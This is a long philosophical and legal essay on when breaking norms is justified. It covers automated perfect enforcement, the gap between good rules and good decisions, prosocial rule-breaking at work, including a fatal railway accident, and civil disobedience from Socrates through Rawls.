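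Günther calls perfect law and perfect compliance false ideals. If each driver receives a private limit, she doesn't know what the state requires of anyone else, so drivers can no longer put themselves in one another's place or object together. Power also moves from the legislature to the executive, which handles individual circumstances. The state could answer part of this by publishing the formula and letting drivers compare their limits. That would not resolve Günther's further worry that the system treats citizens as sources of data about their own behaviour rather than, as a democracy does, as people who can give and demand reasons for a law.

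Precision also cannot correct a wrong goal. Software might calculate the ideal speed for moving traffic through the town when the residents would rather have a street their children can cross. Drivers who break the limit won't reveal that mistake either, because they want to go faster still. So this argument for leaving rules breakable is strongest for rules that use a crude measurement as a proxy for a harm, especially old rules that nobody has revised. It is weaker for rules that describe the wrong itself, such as the law against rape, and wherever legislators can and do correct the rules.

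### The single case

Even a well-drawn limit can be wrong in a particular case. Custers describes a driver who speeds past a camera with his wife in labour beside him. A court can cancel the fine once he explains. The town's device would have kept the car at 50 all the way to the hospital. Rich mentions a captain who enters an embargoed port to escape a storm. Criminal law has a defence of necessity for such people, but a court can consider it only after they have broken the law.

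Custers also argues that enforcement should be proportionate. Crossing an empty road against a red light at three in the morning hardly deserves a fine, and in some quiet places the authorities turn the traffic lights off at night. Prosecutors in France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries may decide not to pursue a case. They used to have to make such choices because resources were scarce. Once machines can detect and process every offence, officials find it harder to let a trivial one go. The Netherlands counted 7.8 million traffic offences in 2020.

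Custers, like Hartzog and colleagues, would keep a person in the process. Custers suggests that officers should enforce by default and give a reason whenever they do not. Hartzog and colleagues propose that a government that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep another stage slow and human. In Modesto, California, for example, police officer Steve Silva checked each case from the town's red-light cameras and rejected about a fifth.

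However, the same discretion allows prejudice. Police officers and prosecutors can treat people who resemble them more leniently than people who don't. Rich considers it an advantage of barriers that they apply to everyone alike. Hartzog and colleagues concede the problem and cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who writes that repeated stops of minority drivers alienate whole communities. Automated traffic enforcement would remove many occasions for those stops.

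Moxie Marlinspike argues in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) that American federal law is so extensive that almost everyone has broken some part of it, perhaps by possessing a lobster below the legal size. If officials can see every violation and choose which ones to punish, they can punish anyone they like. Automating detection and leaving the final decision to a person would give officials this power. That is safe only if they have to give reasons that somebody else can check. A barrier that makes the violation impossible avoids the danger, since it leaves no offence to punish.

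Designers can also build exceptions into a barrier. The town's device could have a button that lets a driver exceed 50 in an emergency and records each use. A selfish driver would press it too, but a court could later distinguish him from the man whose wife was in labour. The button would bring back ordinary enforcement, which may be the best arrangement for speeding. Rich is more doubtful about a similar button on an alcohol lock. Drunk people are bad at judging what counts as an emergency, and the police would have to check every use. A lock without exceptions might persuade a man whose wife is about to give birth to stay sober.

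Of the four arguments, the one from single cases is the strongest when a rule has urgent exceptions that a machine cannot recognise and waiting for permission would do serious harm. It is weak when real exceptions are very rare and mistaking an ordinary case for one is dangerous.

### How law changes, and the comparison with evolution

Custers cares most about the development of law. He describes law as a model both of how people behave and of how they ought to behave. Some gap between the two is normal, but when many people break a rule, this may show that the rule is no longer fair, and perfect enforcement hides that sign. Parliament can still debate the rule, but Custers argues that people who suffer under an unjust law, as under apartheid in South Africa, often have to resist it before anyone will negotiate with them.

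Technoregulation makes rules even harder to challenge. People may not know who set a rule or which court could hear a complaint. Rich adds that a trial at least takes place in public, whereas someone who meets a barrier may not realise that the government has removed an option. When nobody can break a rule, courts also lose the test cases that prosecutions provide. The Lovings, for instance, could contest Virginia's ban on interracial marriage because the state had convicted them of breaking it.

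Custers explains the value of violation by analogy with evolutionary biology. Sexual reproduction and mutation create genetic variation within a species. Natural selection favours the best-adapted animals, and a species with more variation is more likely to survive. In law, variation comes from departures from the rules, including civil disobedience, gaps in enforcement, and the discretion of officers and judges. Selection occurs when officials stop applying a rule or legislators repeal it, and public support corresponds to survival. Custers adds that evolution need not bring improvement and that most deviations, like most mutations, are not beneficial, but he values them because they give legislators and courts something to choose from.

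His example of a rule that did not survive is the law against blasphemy. Many Western countries once made it a crime to show contempt for God or sacred objects. He says they no longer enforced these laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and that many, including Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, later repealed them.

The order of events fits the comparison, but it does not show that blasphemers brought about the repeal. Declining belief could explain why people blasphemed more freely, why prosecutors lost interest and why parliaments acted. Anyone could read a blasphemous book, and prosecutors chose to leave its author alone, so blasphemers did not depend on escaping notice. Prosecutors would have learned little new from perfect surveillance. A filter that deleted blasphemous passages before publication would have made a much bigger difference, because nobody could then have seen that the passages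 did no harm.

The comparison is also weak because animals pass their genes to their offspring, whereas a driver who does 70 doesn't affect the speed limit unless somebody copies her or argues from her case. Mathematical models of how norms change specify such a step, but Custers does not.

Law also has plenty of other sources of variation. Custers himself reports that the European Union and its predecessor have adopted more than 100,000 legislative acts since 1957, and that the Netherlands amends its existing laws every five years on average. Neighbouring countries try out different rules. Governments can also run trials. The town, for example, could raise the limit to 60 on one street for a year and count the accidents. It would learn more from this than from drivers who speed at unpredictable times and hide it.

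Mutations also happen without regard to what an animal needs, whereas people usually break rules for a purpose. Tax evaders look for ways to pay less tax, and what they discover rarely helps the treasury except by showing it which loopholes to close. A principled violator is more likely to try something that others could accept, since she is prepared to let them do the same. Natural selection also happens without anyone choosing, whereas officials, legislators and lobbyists decide which departures from the law to tolerate. They have interests of their own, so a bad rule can last for a century if it profits the people who could repeal it.

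A narrower version of Custers's argument holds despite these objections. Legislatures and trial schemes test only the alternatives that people in power are willing to consider, so a group without votes or sympathy may have no way to show that a rule is unnecessary except by breaking it.

Custers nevertheless denies that citizens should have a legal right to break the law. He calls such a right an oxymoron, since rules would be pointless if people could choose which ones to follow. In his view, any such right would have to belong to enforcement officers, as a right not to enforce. Günther also accepts that there may be no right to deviate from norms, but insists that people who follow norms differ from machines because they are free to deviate.

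The German lawyer Timo Rademacher uses the idea of a "right to violate the law" to look for new constitutional limits on technologies that force people to comply. Lawyers have usually objected that such technologies intimidate law-abiding people and affect many who have done nothing wrong. Rademacher thinks these objections lose weight as artificial intelligence becomes more powerful. A right to violate the law would be an objection even to a system that stopped only the guilty. But such a right would need careful limits, because a fraudster could invoke it as readily as a dissident.

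### Marijuana, same-sex marriage and perfect enforcement

Mill wanted room for what he called "experiments of living", in which people find out how good a way of life is by trying it. He wrote that in his own age "the mere refusal to bend the knee to custom, is itself a service". Marlinspike's essay makes a similar argument about surveillance. When he wrote it, Colorado and Washington had recently legalised marijuana, and Minnesota had legalised same-sex marriage, although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Marlinspike asks readers to imagine that the police in these states had caught every offender since the 1850s. Nobody there would have tried the drug or known a same-sex couple, so he doubts that voters would ever have wanted to change either law. He argues that free speech would not have been enough, because people's desires depend on what they have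 experienced.

Schneier endorsed the argument and described the process in more detail in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018). A few people try something forbidden in private and find that it does no harm. They form a community, then a movement, and eventually win over the public openly. He suggests that with today's surveillance, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s might have lasted to this day, because the police could have closed the secret bars and fewer people would have asked what life without the ban would be like.

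Both writers explain persuasively how these changes happened, but they do not show that the laws could have changed only this way. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that people could try things in another state or country. Another replied that this helps only people who can leave and are allowed into the other country. Americans had also used cannabis legally before the states banned it, so some knowledge of it would have survived even perfect enforcement.

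The Minnesota example counts against the argument in one respect. A same-sex couple there could hold a wedding, but they could not break the rule that kept them from marrying, because the state did not count them as married. The rule worked more like a barrier than a prohibition, and it still changed. Couples had been able to break the law against sodomy, but they no longer needed to during the last twelve years before same-sex marriage became legal. Their lives together surely changed their neighbours' minds, but by then they were living together lawfully.

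Perfect enforcement could either hasten the repeal of a bad law or prevent it. If the police had caught every marijuana smoker, they would have arrested the children of judges and senators, and repeal might have come sooner. Gay couples were a smaller and more despised group, and if the police had caught all of them, their movement might never have started. This thought experiment can't establish what would have happened in either case, but it suggests that strict enforcement most protects bad laws whose burden falls on people with little influence.

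The privacy that Schneier defends hid couples who smoked cannabis at home, but also men who beat their wives. His argument therefore holds for bans on private conduct among consenting adults, particularly where a minority has no lawful place to show that the conduct is harmless. Mill would have gone further and removed such bans altogether; he did not ask for laws that people could evade. He thought that society may control acts that harm others without good cause, and must do so in the more important cases.

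### The case for prevention

Fining or imprisoning a speeding driver who hits a child will not heal the child, but preventing the speeding can keep the child from being hit. Rich points out that prevention also spares the offender a conviction and the offender's family the loss of a parent or an income. The public saves the cost of the investigation, the trial and the prison place, which he puts at a little under $24,000 a year. Innocent people also benefit, because the police have less reason to stop and question them.

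Rich tests his reasoning on a sensor, then under development, that would keep a car from moving if the driver had drunk more than the legal limit. Accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. Rich considers whether an offence is serious enough for criminal law, whether the ban protects only the offender from himself, and whether the conduct deserves constitutional protection. Drunk driving endangers other people and is not constitutionally protected. He acknowledges that some critics call the drunk-driving laws unjust and would lose a way to challenge them, but he does not put those laws in the same class as the ban on interracial marriage. Günther also finds it hard to see how anyone could publicly object to preventing the harm that speeding and drunk driving cause, but he sees the danger in how far such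 measures spread.

Murder is the hardest case for anyone who wants every law to be breakable. Hartzog and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's observation that murder is a good candidate for prevention by design because few people would choose to tolerate one. Letting people earn credit for choosing not to kill doesn't justify any deaths. Lawyers do revise the law of homicide, for example on provocation, but they can use past and imaginary cases and don't need new victims. Only the argument that breaking a rule can be justified in a particular case still applies. A barrier against killing would have to distinguish a murderer from someone fighting off a murderer, because stopping both would help the attacker.

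Prevention is seldom complete, so the prohibition has to stay in force even when a barrier is in place. Rich warns that the people who get around an alcohol lock are likely to be the most determined drunk drivers, and that their risk of arrest could fall if the police assumed the lock had solved the problem.

A barrier can also provoke resistance without anyone breaking it. In the 1970s, American regulators briefly required new cars to have a lock that prevented driving without a seat belt. Drivers complained of "Big Brotherism", and Congress forbade the requirement. Drivers encountered the lock every time they got into the car and knew whom to blame. A filter that removes a web page before anyone has read it gives people much less to complain about, and Rich's worry about hidden enforcement is most serious in such cases.

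## When breaking a norm is justified

Suppose a driver does 80 through a town where the limit is 50 because his passenger is bleeding badly and no ambulance can come in time. He has a justification if speeding was right, or at least permissible, even though the limit applied to him. If the passenger only had a nosebleed and the driver panicked at the sight of blood, he has at most an excuse. Speeding was wrong, but he is less to blame than someone who was merely impatient. If the traffic code has a built-in exception for ambulances, an ambulance driver needs neither a justification nor an excuse, because he hasn't broken the limit.

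These differences affect what other people should do. A bystander who understood the situation would have reason to clear the road for the justified driver, but to stop the panicking one and calm him down. Both men owe the police an explanation, whereas the ambulance driver does not. Unlike a protester who breaks a law in order to change it, the man with the bleeding passenger does not object to the limit. He would want everyone, including himself, to keep to 50 the next day.

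In *The Gap*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1991) quotes the defence of necessity from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. The defence justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid some harm, provided this harm is greater than the one the law was meant to prevent. It is unavailable if the law already deals specifically with the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence.

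Thomas Aquinas described such cases differently. Bench-Capon and Modgil's *When and How to Violate Norms* quotes his view that a person in urgent danger who takes someone else's property, having no other remedy, is not properly speaking a thief. If Aquinas is right, every justified violation is an unwritten exception, and nobody ever justifiably breaks a norm. But this changes only the description. The traffic code has no provision allowing the driver to do 80, so he still has to decide for himself and answer for it afterwards. It is clearer to say that he was right to break the limit, and to use "exception" for a case that a norm's wording covers but where departing from the norm serves its purpose better.

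### Why general rules misfire

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why even good rules produce exceptions. A rule is a generalisation, so it can cover both too much and too little. A restaurant bans dogs because dogs often annoy diners, but the ban also keeps out a guide dog that would lie quietly under the table, and it does nothing about a screaming toddler. Similarly, a speed limit slows drivers who could safely go faster and permits driving at 45 in fog. The reason to break a rule arises when it covers too much rather than too little, since a driver in fog can obey the limit and still go slower.

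Schauer calls rules "entrenched" generalisations because people let them settle what to do even when they can see that the rule's purpose is not at stake. If the waiter let in every dog that looked calm, the restaurant would have a policy about annoying animals rather than a rule about dogs. Entrenchment saves time and makes people predictable. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that wise people treat their own principles in a similar way, thinking hard about an important moral question and then keeping the answer in a fairly simple form so that they needn't think so much the next time.

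Writing exceptions into a rule helps only up to a point. Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of a park that bans vehicles to keep visitors safe. A visitor then has a heart attack and needs an ambulance. The town could exempt ambulances, but the next patient might arrive at the gate in a taxi. Drivers also cross to the wrong side of the road on almost every journey to get round parked cars, and they still have to choose how to break the rule. Pulling out may be disastrous if the oncoming car can't stop, and mounting the pavement instead puts pedestrians at risk.

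### The gap between good rules and good decisions

Legislators could add a clause that lets drivers exceed the limit whenever that is best, all things considered. Alexander explains that drivers would sometimes use the clause when they shouldn't, and that their mistakes could do more harm than the correct uses did good. The strict limit would then be the better rule, even though drivers ought to break it sometimes. Alexander uses the term "the gap" for this mismatch, in which a rule-maker has good reason to demand obedience in every case while a subject has good reason to disobey in a particular case. Alexander and Sherwin (2001), in *The Rule of Rules*, argue that this conflict makes authoritative rules the central problem of legal philosophy.

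In an invented example, a rule applies to 100 cases, of which 5 are true exceptions and 95 are ordinary. An agent who judges each case for herself correctly breaks the rule in 4 of the exceptions but also breaks it in 10 ordinary cases. Compared with obeying, each right violation gains 3 and each wrong one loses 2. She gains 4 × 3 = 12 and loses 10 × 2 = 20, so she ends up 8 worse off than if she had always obeyed. With only 5 wrong violations, she would lose 10 and end up 2 better off. The table adds an agent who breaks the rule only in the most obvious cases and one who never makes a mistake.

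| How the agent decides | Right departures | Wrong departures | Result against strict obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges each case, with 10 mistakes | 4 | 10 | −8 |
| Judges each case, with 5 mistakes | 4 | 5 | +2 |
| Departs only in the most obvious cases | 2 | 1 | +4 |
| Never makes a mistake | 5 | 0 | +15 |

The agent who loses 8 recognises four exceptions out of five and misjudges only about one ordinary case in ten. But ordinary cases are nineteen times as common as exceptions, so only 4 of her 14 departures, or 29 per cent, are right. With these gains and losses, a departure is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the case is a true exception is above 40 per cent. If a wrong departure lost 20 instead of 2, as it might outside a school, the chance would have to be above about 87 per cent.

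Suppose half the people under the rule make ten mistakes and half make five. Letting everyone judge would lead to an average loss of 3 per person, so a rule-maker who can't tell the two groups apart should demand strict obedience. The more accurate half would still do better by ignoring the demand. But people can't tell which half they belong to by how sure they feel, because the agent with ten mistakes thought she was right all 14 times. Her past record would be better evidence, especially if somebody else checked it. The example also assumes honest mistakes, but a driver who is late has a motive to see emergencies that aren't there.

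Still, rule-makers do not always deserve more trust. Alexander says they might because they may have more expertise and can think about the general problem in better conditions than someone who has to act at once. Both reasons are weak if the rule-maker is ignorant or self-interested. The rule may also be a bad one. If 20 of the 100 cases were exceptions and the agent spotted 16 of them, she would come out 28 ahead even with her ten mistakes.

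Schauer hoped to reduce the conflict by giving rules extra weight, so that people would break them only when the reasons for doing so outweighed the reasons against by a clear margin. Suppose that margin is 10, and the reasons for speeding tonight outweigh the reasons against by 4. Under Schauer's proposal, the driver should obey the limit even though speeding would be better. Alexander points out that there is still a gap between what the rule requires and what is best.

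Punishment does not remove it either. A likely fine gives drivers another reason to obey, but Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, notes that the threat depends on officials who are willing to carry it out, and a judge may well refuse to fine a man who has saved his passenger's life. Schauer would punish people who broke a rule in good faith only if officials thought their judgment had been mistaken. Alexander replies that such leniency may encourage too many unjustified violations, and that it still punishes people for honest errors. The first worry seems small for the drive to hospital, since a court can ask for the hospital's records and has more time to think than the driver had. It is more serious where an emergency is easy to invent.

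Sherwin finds more promise in the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Because people have limited time to deliberate, it can be rational to form an intention, such as always keeping to the speed limit, and act on it without reconsidering. People who do this never ask whether tonight is an exception, so they aren't acting against their own judgement. Sherwin objects that evidence can make it irresponsible not to ask. She recalls W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about his ship's safety and sent it out with passengers, only for it to sink. But she accepts that nobody can think through all the evidence they come across. Bratman's theory therefore suits the commuter, who has no need to reconsider the speed limit every morning, but doesn't help the man with the bleeding passenger, who can hardly avoid noticing that this drive is different.

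If the gap can't be closed, an official who enforces a norm and a person who breaks it may both be acting rightly. In *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One*, Alexander (2026) recalls that he and Schauer applied this idea to Abraham Lincoln. In 1857 the US Supreme Court held in the Dred Scott case that Black people could not be citizens and that Congress could not restrict slavery, and Lincoln refused to accept its reasoning as binding. Alexander and Schauer generally wanted officials to follow the Court even when it was mistaken, but they saw no inconsistency in saying that the Court was right to demand obedience and Lincoln was morally right to disobey. Alexander accepts the uncomfortable result that a legal system will punish some morally innocent people, which means that punishment does not prove a violation was wrong.

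### Ross, Rawls and Gert

Alexander treats the gap as a problem about consequences. But W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), thought that people have several basic duties that do not reduce to producing the best results, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it settles what to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if she can help the victims of an accident instead. The promise still counts, though, and she owes her friend an explanation and perhaps some amends. Ross can therefore explain why a norm still holds after a justified violation.

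Critics complain that Ross doesn't rank duties, so two people can weigh the same duties differently and each claim to be right. Ross admitted that there was no general formula and that people have to judge each case. He could add that his list at least limits which reasons count, since nobody has a duty, for example, to reach the cinema on time. This is a fair answer to the demand for a formula, but it doesn't address the ten mistakes in the invented example, because people can misjudge duties as easily as consequences.

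In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an action within it. Some rules only summarise past experience, and people may set them aside in unusual cases. Others define a practice, as the rules of baseball do, and a batter can't ask for a fourth strike just because it would be best on the whole this once. Rawls thought that promising was similar. The practice allows some defences for breaking a promise, but it doesn't let people break one whenever that seems best, since the point of promising is to give up that freedom. Someone who thinks the practice is bad can argue for reforming it, but that is different from making an exception for herself.

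The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused views of this kind of "rule worship" and asked why anyone should obey a rule when everyone agrees that breaking it would do more good this time. Rawls's answer works where the rule creates the thing people want, because a promise is worth little if the promiser may reconsider it at any time. It works less well for the speed limit, because people can drive without a limit, and a driver who does 80 to the hospital is still driving. Rawls did not claim that every rule defines a practice, so his argument supports strictness about promises and games more than about traffic.

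Bernard Gert's test in *Morality* (1998) comes closest to dealing with the gap. Gert lists ten general moral rules, among them not to kill, not to deceive and to obey the law. To judge a violation, one first describes what kind of violation it is, using only morally relevant facts such as the harms it causes and prevents and the alternatives available. One then compares what would happen if everybody knew that this kind of violation was allowed with what would happen if everybody knew that it was not. A violation is strongly justified if all informed, impartial and rational people would publicly allow it, weakly justified if they would disagree about allowing it, and unjustified if none of them would allow it.

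Speeding on a clear road to save a life is probably strongly justified. Speeding because one is late for work is unjustified, since a speed limit that everyone knew late drivers could ignore would protect nobody. Speeding to reach a dying parent in time may be weakly justified, because impartial people could disagree about whether the comfort outweighs the risk. Gert's test accounts for human error, since a permission that everybody knows about is also available to people who will misuse it.

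For the same reason, the test seems unfair to people with unusually good judgement. A rally driver might know that she can safely drive at 70, and if she does it secretly, nobody will follow her example. Gert replies that morality is a public system that applies to everyone, so she can't claim a permission that she would have to deny to equally confident but less skilled drivers. A more troublesome objection is that people can describe the "kind" of violation so narrowly that it fits only themselves. Gert blocks the crudest attempts by excluding facts such as the violator's name, but people can still disagree about which facts are relevant. The test is most useful for exposing selfish violations that someone presents as emergencies, and it settles fewer of the cases in which decent people disagree.

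### Breaking rules to get the work done

In the workshop paper that Noriega and Sensoy published, Castelfranchi notes that people also violate norms for "functional reasons", to solve problems intelligently at work. In a functional violation, a worker breaks an organisation's rule to do the job that the rule was meant to serve. She does not want to weaken the rule, but Castelfranchi thinks that she weakens it anyway. He had already discussed the informal side of social order, including control from below, in *Formalising the informal?* (2003).

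Work-to-rule strikes suggest how much organisations rely on such violations. Employees follow every written rule to the letter and do nothing the rules don't require, and work slows or stops. *Fighting corruption with transparent organizations* similarly argues that organisations need some hidden rule-breaking to remain adaptable, and that strict anti-corruption programmes may leave them with a permanent work-to-rule. The strikes are imperfect evidence because strikers also stop working overtime and making voluntary extra effort, neither of which breaks rules, so the delay doesn't show how much normal output depends on violations.

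*Inevitable violations?* (Catino, 2026) describes a 1990s study of British Rail shunters, the workers who couple wagons together. Because moving wagons had crushed people between their buffers, the rules forbade shunters to stand between two wagons until both had stopped. But many couplings were too short to connect once the buffers had fully extended, and the best way to join them was to stand between the wagons as they eased together. With these couplings, a shunter could hardly make up the train without breaking the rule. The violation alone did not usually kill anyone. Accidents happened when a shunter who was already between the wagons slipped, lost concentration or stood in the wrong place. Dismissing a shunter for breaking the rule would have left his replacement with the same problem, whereas longer couplings would have removed the reason to break it.

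A functional violation can also become so familiar that people stop seeing the danger. Just before midnight on 30 August 2023, a train travelling at about 100 kilometres an hour killed five maintenance workers at Brandizzo, near Turin. According to Catino, the man in charge of operations had told them to start although the traffic controller had refused permission in three telephone calls. He wanted to finish on time because delays brought financial penalties for the company that ran the network, and he apparently thought the last train had passed. Starting early was common elsewhere too. In the days after the accident, prosecutors and unions received hundreds of reports from workers who said that managers had sent them onto the tracks without authorisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which a group repeats a violation until its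 members no longer think it wrong.

In the terms of the invented example, the railway workers mistakenly counted every early start that ended safely as a right departure from the rule, because they finished on time and nobody was hurt. The harm from a wrong departure was enormous but rare, so a crew could break the rule for years without learning that the risk was too high. Personal experience is a poor guide to whether a safety rule is unnecessary, even for people who know the job well. *PAVE* (2026), a design for software agents that weigh when to break rules, treats it as a separate failure when violations spread by copying.

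A violation may also help the work less than the people who commit it think. Catino's other case concerns the council that appoints Italy's senior judges and prosecutors. After a reform in 2006, a commission of six had to compare candidates on about 30 indicators, and it received 1,050 applications between 2014 and 2018. In practice, factions within the judges' association bargained over the posts and the council approved the result. Catino argues that the procedure was too cumbersome to follow. That explains why the council ignored the files, but not why it chose people by faction instead of by some quicker test of merit. Choosing by faction filled the posts and also gave the factions power.

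Management researchers study related conduct called "prosocial rule-breaking", a term Elizabeth Morrison introduced in 2006. An employee breaks a formal rule to work more efficiently, help a colleague or serve a customer better. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations* reviewed 254 publications on rule-breaking and found much more about why people do it than about what happens afterwards. In one of the few results on consequences, Dahling and colleagues found in 2012 that employees who broke rules for prosocial reasons received lower performance ratings from both supervisors and co-workers. This could mean that they worked less well, or only that others disapproved. Well-intentioned rule-breaking can also favour some people over others. Another study in Gill's review found that public servants were readier to bend rules for clients who seemed needy and deserving, which is unfair to people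 who make a worse impression.

Busby and Iszatt-White report in *Rationalizing Violation* that researchers are sharply divided over whether breaking safety rules is a dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by. The railway cases suggest that it can be either, depending on the rule and on who bears the risk. A clerk who skips a redundant form to help a customer can usually correct a mistake the next day, while a foreman who starts work before the line is closed risks other people's lives. Catino mentions a suggestion that managers could use patterns of violation to find outdated rules. They can do this only if workers feel able to report what they do, and workers who expect punishment for every violation have good reason not to.

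## Civil disobedience and conscientious refusal

The railway shunters and the man who sped to the hospital were not trying to change the rules they broke. Other people break a norm because they reject it. This is principled defiance when they act on values that they are ready to state and apply to others. Civil disobedience is addressed to other people and aims to change a law or policy, as when a man burns his draft card in public to turn others against a war. A conscientious refuser, such as a man who simply tells the draft board that he will not kill anyone, wants to avoid doing what he believes is wrong, whether or not the war goes on.

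The moral case for defying a norm one rejects has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The norm is seriously unjust.
2. There is no duty to obey it, or the reasons for breaking it outweigh that duty.
3. The chosen breach is a fitting response to the injustice.
4. So the breach is justified.

### Socrates, Thoreau and King

In 399 BC an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death, and his friend Crito offered to help him escape. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates refuses and imagines the laws of Athens arguing with him. They call a man who disobeys them "thrice wrong", because they are like parents to him, they educated him, and he agreed to obey them. He agreed by staying in Athens, since any Athenian who disliked the laws could take his property and live elsewhere. The laws conclude that a citizen must either obey them or convince them that their commands are unjust.

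Staying in a country shows agreement only if leaving is a realistic choice. David Hume later compared the argument to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Socrates also did not always favour obedience. In Plato's *Apology*, he tells the jury that he would go on philosophising even if they released him on condition that he stop. His argument in prison is easier to defend as a case against escaping punishment than as a case against all disobedience.

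The American essayist Henry David Thoreau refused for years to pay his state's poll tax, to protest slavery, the war with Mexico and the extermination of Native Americans. A constable took him to jail in 1846. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he defended the refusal in a lecture two years later as a way to withdraw cooperation from the government, and urged his neighbours to do the same. The phrase "civil disobedience" comes from the lecture's title when it was published in 1866, after his death.

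Martin Luther King was in jail for his part in demonstrations against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, when eight white religious leaders called the protests "unwise and untimely". King (1963) replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that a nonviolent campaign has four steps: finding out whether injustices exist, negotiating, "self purification" and direct action. He said the Birmingham campaigners had gone through all four.

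King also gave two tests for an unjust law. A law is unjust if a majority forces a minority to obey it without being bound by it themselves, or if it burdens people who had no part in making it because they could not vote. Alabama's segregation laws were unjust by both tests. The second test also answers the argument made by the laws of Athens, since Black citizens could hardly have agreed to laws, or persuaded a legislature to drop them, when the state kept them from electing it. But King agreed with Socrates about accepting punishment, and held that a person who breaks an unjust law should do so openly.

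### How unjust the norm must be

Rawls gives the most influential modern account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It concerns a nearly just democracy in which some serious injustices remain. Rawls would normally restrict civil disobedience there to serious violations of equal basic liberties and blatant violations of equal opportunity, as when a minority is forbidden to vote, own property or practise its religion. He excludes most tax laws, even unfair ones, because people need statistics and economic theory to judge whether a tax is unjust, and self-interest easily distorts their judgement. The majority is also less likely to recognise the injustice.

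Critics say Rawls's account leaves out too much. Peter Singer, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that people may also protest against the treatment of animals, which most of their fellow citizens do not regard as a matter of justice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a distinction similar to Rawls's in the 1980s, when protesters opposed the stationing of American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. He thought their case rested on a judgement about policy, which made civil disobedience very hard to justify. Norman, in *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, agreed with assessing protest by the kind of conviction behind it, but rejected Dworkin's conclusion about the missile protests.

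Rawls's restriction combines the questions of how bad an injustice is and how easily the majority can see it. Slavery was no less unjust in places where most voters approved of it. An appeal to their sense of justice would probably have failed, but that is a reason to choose another kind of resistance. The restriction does have the merit that a protester is less likely to be mistaken about whether a law takes away her vote than about what a tax will do over twenty years.

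Protesters often break a law other than the one they oppose. Krahn (2025), in *Civil Disobedience*, describes Black activists who sat at "whites-only" lunch counters, and members of the group ACT UP who lay down in public places as if dead to protest against the American government's neglect of AIDS. The lunch-counter activists defied segregation directly. ACT UP could not protest this way because government neglect is not a law that people can break. Rawls accepts such indirect disobedience, pointing out that nobody should commit treason to protest against a harsh treason law. But the laws that keep streets clear are just, so anyone who breaks them in protest has to show that the protest justifies doing so.

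### Whether people must obey an unjust law

Citizens benefit when others obey laws they dislike, so refusing to do the same seems unfair. In a democracy, a minority that loses a vote and then breaks the law also appears to put its own opinion above everyone else's, and some critics call this political blackmail.

Since the philosopher A. John Simmons attacked the usual arguments in 1979, many writers have doubted that there is a general moral duty to obey the law. If they are right, the second premise is easy to satisfy, although people would still have other reasons not to speed past a school. Rawls does accept a duty to obey, which he derives from a natural duty of justice and a "duty of civility", as Simmons explains in *Disobedience and Its Objects* (2010). But Rawls thinks that citizens who have long suffered serious injustice need not submit to it, and that obligations of fairness towards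 the political system fall mainly on people who have done well out of it.

David Lefkowitz (2007), in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, revises the duty to obey the law instead of denying it. He argues that citizens of a legitimate democracy must either obey the law or disobey it publicly, within certain limits. This resembles the choice in the *Crito* between obeying and convincing. He reasons that a democracy has to end its debates in order to act, and that the losing side might have won with more money or time. Its members should therefore be able to keep contesting the decision in ways that make up for bad luck. Every losing side can claim this, including one that lost because its arguments were bad. Lefkowitz can accept that because he is defending a right to protest, which people can have even when their cause is bad.

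### Which kinds of breach are fitting

Rawls defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually intended to change laws or policies. He compares it to a speech addressed to the majority's sense of justice. For the act to be justified, ordinary political appeals must normally have failed, though protesters need not have tried every legal method, since they could repeat those forever. If many minorities have equally good grounds for disobedience, they should coordinate so that their protests do not jointly undermine a just constitution. Later writers have challenged four other parts of the account.

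Rawls wants protesters to act openly and give fair notice. But if anti-nuclear activists announce when they will enter a military base, guards will stop them. Some theorists therefore ask only that protesters take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after secretly copying documents about American surveillance.

Rawls excludes violence from civil disobedience because it obscures the message and interferes with other people's liberties. Critics reply that burning an empty police car can convey a message very clearly, and that a peaceful act can do more harm than a violent one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a lawful strike by ambulance workers. Whether an act is violent is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it does, but the objection to injuring people remains.

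Rawls also expects civil disobedients to express fidelity to law, meaning respect for the legal system as a whole even as they break one of its laws. Critics mainly object that people may owe no such respect to a system that oppresses them. Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating Political Authority*, notes that two otherwise very different critics, the radical democrat Robin Celikates and the liberal Kimberley Brownlee, both reject this requirement. Jubb himself objects that Rawls treats a political order as either legitimate or not, when a government can have a real mandate from voters and still fail to protect some people's basic liberties. Rawls said that his theory did not cover societies far from justice, where he saw no difficulty in justifying nonviolent resistance. This limit protects the theory from many counterexamples, but makes it doubtful that the theory covers Alabama in 1963.

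Finally, Rawls expects protesters to accept the legal consequences to convince others that they are sincere, though he does not think they deserve punishment. The historian Howard Zinn objected that the state is wrong to punish an act that was right, and that protesters may fairly resist the punishment too. Others point out that it is unreasonable to expect someone to accept a very long sentence to prove good faith.

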